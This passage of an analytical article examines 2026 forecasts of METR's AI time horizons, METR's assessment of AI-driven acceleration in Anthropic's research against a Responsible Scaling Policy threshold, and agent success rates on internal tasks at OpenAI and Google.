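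Claude Opus 4.6 changed her mind. In early March, METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with a very wide interval, but she gave more weight to its results on individual tasks than to that figure. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in six attempts, and four every time. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months, although these had unusually precise specifications. She thought it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress at that pace. Her new guess for the horizon by then was more than 100 hours.

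Cotra also doubted that the time horizon would stay meaningful at that length. A one-hour debugging task is hard to split up because each step depends on the one before, but a month-long project can usually be divided among several people. If agents can complete 80-hour tasks and divide larger projects into pieces of that size, their time horizon could become much longer without a matching increase in skill. Her colleague Tom Cunningham suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take. Counting the mentions of horses in *Anna Karenina* might take one person ten hours, but 300 people could do it in a minute or so. Cotra expected dividing projects to work only partly, since planning the division can itself be a long task. But the possibility makes it hard to put an upper limit on a forecast.

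The longest horizon reported by December from METR's November tests was about a working week, for GPT-6 Astra. If a working week is 40 hours, that is 0.7 doublings above Cotra's January median, at her 80th percentile, and 1.3 doublings below her March guess.

The two forecasts had different targets, however. In January she predicted what METR would report, and in March she predicted what agents would be able to do, whether or not METR could measure it. Reports lag behind abilities, and METR says that testing a model usually takes at least one to two weeks. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months after that, the best agents would have reached about 85 hours by the end of December, much closer to the March forecast than to the January one.

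### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey included two questions about METR's 80% horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey began.

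| Group | Median for the best 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Median year for an 80% horizon of 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median forecast for the whole year. It also represented 89% of the growth, measured in doublings, that the median expert expected by December.

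The panellists' median forecasts for the end of 2026 almost exactly match METR's original trend of a doubling every seven months. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in 255 days is a doubling every 216 days, and growth to 3.5 hours is a doubling every 209. The panellists may not have calculated their forecasts this way.

The experts were much more cautious about eight-hour tasks. The seven-month line reaches an 80% horizon of eight hours in September 2027. The experts' medians rise from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the end of 2030, which implies a doubling time of more than three years. Medians from separate questions don't have to fit on one curve, but the median expert apparently expected either a sharp slowdown or some obstacle to showing an eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks.

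GPT-6 Astra may have passed both forecasts. If the usual ratio holds on METR's new tasks, its 80% horizon would be 7 to 10 hours. That is at least twice the experts' median for 2026, and it might reach the eight-hour mark about four years before they expected. Because this estimate depends on the ratio, it is weaker evidence than the result for Mythos Preview.

Experts in an earlier survey, from November and December 2025, also underestimated progress on a coding benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In a September 2025 paper, the institute had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress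 on three older benchmarks: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

A reader objected that the set had only 15 hard problems. Before GPT-5.2, four models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which no earlier model had solved. The objection is a good reason to doubt the size of the jump. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time, and the record is the highest score among many models, so it is likely to include some luck. But the panellists were forecasting the record score, whether or not luck contributed to it, so their forecast was still wrong.

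### Scoring more than the median

Judging a forecast only by its median ignores how confident the forecaster was. Suppose another forecaster had shared Cotra's January median of 24 hours but given 20 and 29 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. A result of 40 hours would be equally far from both medians, but it should count more against the narrower forecast.

A scoring rule called quantile loss does this. For a forecast x of the q-th quantile (q is 0.2 for the 20th percentile) and a result y, the loss is

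q × (y − x) if y is at or above x

(1 − q) × (x − y) if y is below x

The table adds up the losses at the three percentiles, and lower totals are better. The scoring rule is "proper", meaning forecasters minimise their expected loss by stating what they really believe. For time horizons, x and y should be base-2 logarithms, so that the loss is in doublings.

| Forecast (20th percentile, median, 80th percentile) | Loss if the result is 24 hours | Loss if the result is 40 hours |
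|---|---|---|
| Cotra (15, 24, 40) | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Narrower forecast (20, 24, 29) | 0.11 | 0.94 |

The narrower forecast wins if the median is right and loses badly if it is not.

Some forecasters instead state the probability of passing a threshold. The usual score for these forecasts is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are again better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

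In an informal poll, about a dozen METR employees gave an average probability of 68% that the best 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. Traders on Manifold's prediction market *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* put these chances at 71% and 23% on 1 February, with a median just above 20 hours. Interpolating between Cotra's percentiles gives 76% and 33%.

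| Forecaster | Average Brier score if the result is 40 hours | Average Brier score if the result is 30 hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR staff | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Manifold traders | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Cotra | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 50% for both thresholds | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If "about a working week" means 40 hours, Cotra did as well as someone who gave 50% both times, and the other two did worse. If it means 30 hours, all three did well and the traders did best. The ranking therefore depends on which figure is right, and the published accounts of METR's result are too vague to settle that. Using more thresholds would make the score less sensitive to any one of them, and the market offers 18, from 6 to 50 hours.

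Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the institute's expert forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If the two halves are equal, the experts' combined distribution has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of a typical expert. A result can therefore be unlikely under most experts' individual forecasts but not under the combined forecast. Comparing Mythos Preview with the median of 3.4 hours cannot show whether the panel was overconfident.

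One result is not enough to tell whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. By a standard calculation, it takes roughly 180 independent questions to distinguish a forecaster whose "70%" events happen 70% of the time from one whose "70%" events happen 60% of the time.

### Several misses, few independent tests

Counting the low forecasts doesn't show that forecasters consistently underestimate AI, because many of those forecasts may concern the same result. Suppose five people each give a 20% chance that a result will exceed some value, and it does. If their forecasts concerned five unrelated events, the probability of all five surprises would be 0.03%. If all five concerned the same event, the probability would be 20%, and the fifth forecast would add almost no evidence beyond the first.

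For n forecasts whose errors have a typical correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent forecasts is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

The 2026 forecasts of time horizons are close to this case. Cotra, the METR staff and the Manifold traders all predicted the same quantity. The institute's panel predicted the 80% horizon, which METR calculates from the same runs. Other forecasters who revised their views that spring, such as AI Futures Project, were reacting to the same models.

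The LiveCodeBench Pro result is a more independent test, because it comes from another benchmark and an earlier model. But the forecasts for 2025 don't show a consistent bias. Cotra's forecasts for that year were too high on nearly every benchmark, so her underestimate for 2026 looks less like a habit of forecasting too low.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey of 413 people's forecasts for 2025. The median forecasts were about right on benchmarks overall, although Cybench scores rose faster than expected. Two of the project's staff did worst on RE-Bench because they expected too much progress, while Pimpale and colleagues had expected too little on the same benchmark. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so accuracy on one year's benchmarks is little help in choosing between their longer-term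 forecasts.

### A broken trend or the wrong baseline

When a forecast based on a trend turns out too low, either progress has become faster than the trend or the forecaster used a trend line that was already out of date. One way to tell which is to check whether another trend line available at the time would have predicted the result more accurately.

A faster trend would have made Cotra's forecast more accurate. Extending the 212-day trend from Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of 13 hours on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The 118-day trend gives 26 hours, and the pace of 2025 gives 32. The measured horizon of about 40 hours is closest to the last figure, and the remaining gap is small compared with the uncertainty in both measurements. Most of the error therefore came from relying on the seven-year baseline, and a new acceleration in 2026 isn't needed to explain the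 result. The same explanation fits the panel's 3.4 hours.

Another forecast Cotra made on the same day in January supports this reading. She predicted that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year, in line with the index's recent growth of 15.5 points a year. A straight path to 169 would have reached about 160 on 9 June. The actual top score on that date was 162.5, with an interval that includes 160. Her forecasts were roughly on course where she extended the recent trend and too low where she relied on the older one.

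This is still modest evidence about the pace of progress. If individual results typically scatter around a trend line by a factor of two, a 40-hour horizon in September is about 3.4 times as likely under the 118-day trend as under the 212-day one. Someone who initially thought the two trends equally likely would then give the faster one a 77% probability. The panel's error can't be treated as independent evidence, because it reflects many of the same measurements. A forecast based only on the previous year's growth would also have been worse if 2025 had been an unusually fast year.

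Some forecasting errors have little to do with the trend. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had expected 50% horizons to be about four times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's suite, but now thought they were about 20 times as long. This error of 2.3 doublings is larger than Cotra's, but it concerns the gap between two kinds of task, so he could have made it even if he had predicted METR's trend perfectly.

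## Anthropic's models since October 2025: a claimed doubling of the pace

The time-horizon forecasts that proved too low in 2026 were about released models, whose results can be explained without a new acceleration. The strongest evidence of a new acceleration comes from inside one company, Anthropic. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research there. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

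### What METR examined

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, counts of the code its employees wrote, and records of how efficiently it trained its models. They also read internal surveys about how much AI helped each team, and interviewed about 15 employees. But according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

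The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A year at that rate brings as much progress as 23 months at the old pace, which would put Anthropic about 11 months ahead of its earlier trend. The confidence interval implies a lead of 6 to 22 months.

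METR's judgement of "around twice" also draws on the interviews and other internal data. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the index's interval because the index could be an inaccurate measure of what the models can do.

Most but not all of the METR staff who worked on the project agreed with the conclusion, according to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. A clear acceleration would have seemed surprising beforehand, because research usually brings diminishing returns and AI progress depends heavily on growth in computing power. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, thezvi recalls.

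### Dividing one slope by another

The figure of 1.9 is the index's slope after October 2025, in points per year, divided by its slope before then.

In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas illustrates a doubling of the pace with an invented index that gains 15 points a year and then 30. METR's ratio of 1.9 would take the pace from 15 points a year to 28.5.

The claimed doubling comes from dividing the recent pace by the earlier pace, so the earlier period matters as much as the recent one. The next table keeps the recent pace at 28.5 points a year and changes only the earlier pace.

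| Earlier pace | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 12 points a year | 2.4 |
| 15 points a year | 1.9 |
| 18 points a year | 1.6 |

Lowering the earlier pace by three points adds 0.5 to the ratio, while raising it by three points removes only 0.3. This asymmetry helps explain why METR's interval extends further above 1.9 than below it.

METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, and includes the arrival of reasoning models. The industry's record score on Epoch AI's index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, so a doubling of Anthropic's pace since October 2025 would come on top of that earlier speed-up.

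The earlier period may still have been a slow one for Anthropic, which METR lists among the reasons its estimate could be too high. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% faster than METR measured for that period, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.6.

The estimated acceleration also depends on the analyst's choices. Lorica reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

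### One step up or a steeper line

The conclusion also depends on which models the analyst includes. Anthropic's public models can be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after, instead of a doubled pace. The two readings are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose an index had been rising by 12 points a year. If it jumps by 6 points in April 2026 and otherwise keeps its old pace, it will then be about 12 points above its October 2025 level. If its pace instead doubles in October 2025, it will reach about the same level by April 2026.

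| Months after October 2025 | Points gained with one jump | Points gained if the pace doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 9 | 15 | 18 |
| 12 | 18 | 24 |

The two cases give the same score in April. They differ by 6 points in October, but only if the analyst has models from the summer and autumn.

METR had three of Anthropic's models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. thezvi argues that a single jump no longer explains the data once these models are included.

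The example also shows how a one-time jump can look like a faster pace. In the first case, the index gains 18 points in a year instead of 12, a ratio of 1.5, although the underlying pace never changed. Over two years the ratio would drop to 1.25, while a real doubling of the pace would keep it at 2. Another year of results should therefore make the two explanations much easier to tell apart.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical report published with that model, put the pace of progress at 1.7 times the old one. According to Infobae, METR said its own figure of 1.9 was higher because it had added newer unreleased models. A year of progress would equal about 20 months at the old pace by the first estimate and 23 months by the second. This difference is small, and 1.7 is well inside METR's interval, so the higher figure doesn't show that progress sped up again.

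Dating public models by their release and unreleased ones by the end of training would also make the newest models appear too early compared with the others. Suppose release normally comes two months after training. A gain of 24 points that took 14 months would then seem to have taken 12, and a true ratio of 1.7 would come out as 2.0.

Results for released models show less of a change. If horizons had been doubling every 131 days, twice the pace would mean doubling about every 65 days. The doubling time reported from tests by Kinniment and colleagues was about 110 days, which is closer to the old pace. But that figure covers several companies and only public models, so it doesn't contradict a faster pace inside Anthropic.

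### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR's finding that progress sped up is separate from its estimate of the cause. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. Taking the pace as 1.9 times the old one, the acceleration is 0.9, and AI's part of it is 0.72. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace, and AI alone would have raised the old pace to about 1.7 times. (This 1.7, which Lifland and colleagues used in their forecast, is a different quantity from the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card.)

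The 80% figure is for October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, so AI's average share over the year was presumably lower.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train Anthropic's models, did not cause the acceleration. That removes one important alternative explanation, but it doesn't show that AI was responsible because, as Thomas points out, Anthropic may have changed its methods, data and organisation over the same months.

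Some of the direct evidence about AI comes from informal Slack polls of Anthropic's employees. Those using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

Kwa (2026) instead tried to estimate the gain from the amount of code merged. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, but each of the economic models he used implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

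Even if researchers produce twice as much, progress need not be twice as fast, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Here labour includes the work of both people and AI, and research compute is the computing power used for experiments.

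With research compute unchanged, doubling labour makes software progress about 1.5 (2^0.55) times as fast. Making it 1.7 times as fast takes about 2.7 times as much labour, which is compatible with Kwa's estimate. A true 12-fold gain in labour would make progress 3.9 times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range. The employees' answers are therefore hard to accept as a measure of total research labour, although they suggest that AI helps a great deal.

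METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. The redacted material might not have settled the matter, since much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but thought it hard to say by how much.

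One reason to trust METR is that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models and free use of them, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. But trust in METR supports the 1.9 better than the 80%, because the 1.9 comes from scores and a calculation whose outline is public, while the 80% depends on weighing evidence that METR itself found hard to interpret.

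### More computing power for experiments

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano point to higher spending and other inputs as an alternative explanation. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli argues that Anthropic also needs computing power for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, experiments become easier to set up, and the company has a strong incentive to run more of them.

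Suppose labour and research compute both grow by a factor K. The formula then gives

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

so progress also speeds up by a factor of K. Measured in doublings, labour supplies 55% of the gain and computing power 45%. If METR's 80% covers both, AI's own share of the acceleration is 0.55 × 80%, or 44%.

Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the result depends on how closely Anthropic followed them. Chips are expensive, and Anthropic also needs them to train models and serve customers. If research compute doubled only half as many times as labour, AI's share would be 57%.

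This dispute is partly about what it means for AI to cause something. If Anthropic expanded its experiments only because AI had made them easy to set up, then without AI the extra computing power would not have been used for research, and the whole 80% can fairly be credited to AI. Tadepalli's division is more useful for estimating the effect of a limit on research compute. If K is 1.7 and a rule had kept research compute at its old level while labour grew as before, the pace would have risen by a factor of about 1.3 instead. He therefore sees his result as favouring regulation that restricts computing power for research.

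### Catching up with rivals

Anthropic may also have been catching up with its competitors, as Benjamin Todd has suggested. A company that is behind can copy methods that others have shown to work, which is usually faster than finding new ones.

Scores on Epoch AI's index give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Claude 3 Opus scored about 126.5 in March 2024, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. If Anthropic's pace rose 1.9-fold in October 2025, its models gained about 12.5 points a year before then and 24 points a year afterwards, and had reached about 146 at the break. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 two months earlier. About four of the 16 points that Anthropic gained by June would then have gone into matching a model its rival had already released. (This assumes that Anthropic's index behaves like Epoch AI's.)

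Meanwhile, the record across all companies rose by about 15 points a year, the same pace as before. Lorica reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration also falls, to 1.4, when the data include other companies' models. So a doubling of Anthropic's pace doesn't mean the industry's pace doubled.

Catching up with other developers can't explain all of the faster pace. Anthropic held the public record by June 2026 and finished training the three newer models after that. If those models continued the steep trend, their gains came after Anthropic had caught up.

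A changing mix of companies can also make the overall trend accelerate even if no single company's does. Todd described this effect in revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, before METR's report came out. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

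The same can happen with capability records when a faster-improving company takes the lead. This doesn't affect METR's figure of 1.9, which compares Anthropic with its own past, but it could explain some of the 1.4.

### Easily checked tasks

Anthropic's index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so its scores may have sped up more than the models' usefulness in research or other open-ended work. METR gives this as another reason its estimate might be too high, and limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks.

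The error could also go the other way. METR saw signs that growth in the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, and that some growth rates had risen again recently. Automating more research could speed up progress further. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident in it.

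### OpenAI's pretraining series

In November 2026, OpenAI published a series of pretraining results on which the fast and slow periods fall differently from those on Anthropic's index. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The series uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts:

perplexity = e^L

where L is the average prediction error per token, known as the loss. Lower values are better. The philosopher Toby Ord has expressed doubt about the series.

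When progress looks fast or slow on such a chart depends partly on the chart's scale. If perplexity falls from 10 to 8 one year and from 8 to 6.4 the next, a chart of perplexity shows progress slowing from 2 points to 1.6, while a chart of the loss shows a constant pace, with a fall of 0.22 each year.

The series also leaves out the later stages of training, including the reinforcement learning behind much of the progress since 2024. A company's finished models could improve much faster than its pretraining, so the difference in timing is weak evidence against METR's result. But it is another reason not to assume that every company sped up in October 2025.

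### A doubled pace as a safety threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models, uses a doubling of the pace (a ratio of 2) as a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold matters because faster progress leaves less time to test each model and prepare safeguards before a more dangerous one arrives.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but said it was less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. The private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two"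 would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. After reading the November assessment and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in a comment that thezvi quotes that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

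Whether she is right depends on what has to double.

| Quantity | Compared with its earlier level |
|---|---|
| Pace of progress on Anthropic's index | 1.9 times |
| Pace from AI's contribution alone, if AI caused 80% of the acceleration | 1.7 times |
| Pace from AI's contribution alone, if AI caused 44% | 1.4 times |
| Researchers' output, according to Kwa | more than 2 times |

A threshold for individual researchers' output would probably have been crossed by the summer. On METR's central figures, a threshold for the speed-up from AI alone would have been crossed only if the overall pace had reached 2.25 times the old one. It is unclear from the data whether the overall pace doubled. If the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is treated loosely as a probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2.

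Because the estimate is so uncertain, whether Anthropic should have acted by now depends largely on the burden of proof. If it has to act only when the pace has clearly doubled, it can wait until the lower end of the interval passes 2. Under a stricter rule, which requires action unless Anthropic can show that the pace has not doubled, it should have acted already. The stricter rule makes an early warning more useful, because waiting for a clear result could take another year of model releases. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

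## Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google compared with benchmark extrapolations

OpenAI and Google have published how often agents succeed at tasks that the companies' own researchers give them during ordinary work, whereas the scores behind METR's estimate for Anthropic come from tests prepared in advance. At OpenAI, agents working without help completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March 2026 and 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

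The writer Ramez Naam argues that these agents are far less capable at real work than benchmarks imply, and are improving much more slowly. The figures support his first claim well but are weak evidence about how fast the agents are improving.

### How OpenAI counted successes

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) covers January to July. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, then grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need.

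OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and dropped any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Requiring a known outcome probably favours work that is easy to check, because sessions that a researcher abandoned, or that produced something of doubtful value, are more likely to have an uncertain outcome. OpenAI uses "researcher" to mean anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

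OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, extended the series to October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI had updated its method, so the new figures don't simply continue the September chart.

The two posts also differ in how they count human help. In September, OpenAI reported success and intervention separately, and found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. The headline figures in November include only successes without help. If agents succeed at 60% of long tasks but need help in half of those successes, the success rate is 60% by the September standard and 30% by the November one.

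Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the November post.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
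| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The chart resembles OpenAI's but covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

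Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible and for errors in the agents' tools. He doesn't mention a similar correction for Google, so part of the difference between 16 and nine minutes may come from his adjustment.

He estimated the benchmark horizons using the rule that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. These estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

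| | 80% horizon on internal tasks | Benchmark estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | about 9 hours | 33 |
| Google | 9 minutes | about 6 hours | 41 |

The nine-hour figure is an extrapolation, but it falls within the 7 to 10 hours that the usual ratio gives for GPT-6 Astra if its 50% horizon is a working week. A more cautious comparison uses METR's measured 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 3 hours 6 minutes. That is still about 12 times OpenAI's internal figure, even though Mythos Preview is an older model from another company.

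Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart or the AI 2027 curve implied. This slower growth matters more for forecasts than the gap itself because, as he acknowledges, exponential growth quickly makes up even a hundredfold difference, which is only about seven doublings.

Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings. If the internal horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the pace reported from METR's November tests, it would reach nine hours in a year and a half. If it doubled every 19 months, that would take about eight years.

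### Near trend at 50%, far below it at 80%

The two groups of tasks in OpenAI's November post are enough for a rough version of METR's calculation. The results are illustrative, because the calculation assigns every task in a group the same length and uses only two data points per month. The assigned lengths are the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, which are 2.8 hours for the two- to four-hour group and 5.7 hours for the four- to eight-hour group.

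Since the second length is twice the first, the slope of the logistic curve is the difference between the log-odds of success in the two groups:

β = ln(p1/(1 − p1)) − ln(p2/(1 − p2))

Here p1 is the success rate on the shorter tasks and p2 is the rate on the longer ones. For March, the two logarithms are −1.21 and −1.90, so β is 0.69. The 50% horizon, in hours, is then

h50 = 2.83 × (p1/(1 − p1))^(ln 2/β)

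and the 80% horizon is

h80 = h50 / 4^(ln 2/β)

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope (β) | 0.69 | 0.46 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At a 50% success rate, the internal horizon doubled in less than the seven months of METR's original trend but more than the 3.6 months reported in November. At 80%, it hardly grew. Progress inside OpenAI could therefore look close to trend or nearly stopped, depending on which success rate is used.

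Both horizons come from the same four success rates. They grew at different speeds because the curve flattened, as agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, relative to where they started. If β had stayed at 0.69, the 80% horizon would have reached 33 minutes in October and would also have doubled every five months. METR's result for Claude Opus 4.5 had shown a similar flattening, with a jump in the 50% horizon and none in the 80% horizon.

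The October figure happens to match Naam's 16 minutes. This only weakly supports his estimate, because his number includes an upward correction and the calculation here doesn't.

### How much two percentage points matter

The 80% horizon in this calculation is an extrapolation. Neither group had a success rate above 46%, so the curve must extend from tasks lasting hours to tasks lasting minutes to reach 80%. A small error in the success rates changes the curve's slope, which affects the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. The next table shows the effect of changing each October rate by two percentage points while keeping the March rates the same.

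| October success rates (shorter and longer tasks) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Doubling time of the 80% horizon since March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% and 37% | 1.6 hours | 3.5 minutes | none, because it shrank |
| 46% and 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 48% and 33% | 2.6 hours | 34 minutes | 5 months |

The apparent slowdown disappears if the results are two points higher on the shorter tasks and two points lower on the longer ones. Errors of that size are likely unless OpenAI had a great deal of data. A group of 50 sessions, the minimum in the September post, would give a standard error of about seven points. Reducing it to two points would take about 600 sessions, and the classifier could still make mistakes that more sessions wouldn't remove.

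Naam had more data than these two groups, because OpenAI's charts cover several task lengths month by month. Results on tasks of a few minutes would give a much better estimate of the 80% horizon, and a low success rate on those tasks would be direct evidence for his claim. But the published rates for tasks of two hours or more cannot show that reliability stalled.

### Tasks that no agent could complete

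An agent working on a benchmark usually gets clear instructions and a task that someone has confirmed is possible. A researcher may ask for something vague, change their mind halfway, or request a fix that can't work. The agent's tools may also fail. These problems can ruin a ten-minute task as easily as a day-long one, but METR's logistic curve doesn't account for them, because it approaches 100% success as tasks get shorter.

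Suppose a fixed share c of tasks is impossible whatever the agent's ability. The observed success rate is then

P = (1 − c) × (success rate on the possible tasks)

If c is 10%, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. If c is more than 20%, no agent can reach 80% at any length, however capable it is. Dividing OpenAI's published rates by 1 − c and fitting the curve again shows how much this matters. (OpenAI has not published a value for c, so the shares here are invented.)

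| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

If a constant share of tasks is impossible, those tasks make up a growing part of the remaining failures as agents get better, so they hide more of the improvement. With c at 20%, the doubling time of the 80% horizon falls from 19 months to six, which is close to METR's original trend. This assumption changes the estimated pace much more than the estimated gap, since even 44 minutes is only about a twelfth of the nine-hour benchmark estimate.

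Naam made a correction of this kind and says it leaves his overall conclusions much the same. That is convincing for the size of the gap. Whether it holds for the pace depends on how large the share is and whether it stayed constant between March and October.

The correction would also hide a real weakness if it excluded every unclear request. Ambiguous requests are part of research, and a good human colleague would ask what was meant or notice that the plan could not work. Without any such tasks, the data would again measure something closer to benchmark performance. It still makes sense to exclude failures caused by a broken tool.

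### Who the human is

The two measures may also base task length on different people. METR's times represent a skilled newcomer, not an expert who knows the code. Naam says the expert can be up to ten times faster, and a tenfold difference would reduce his gaps from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4.

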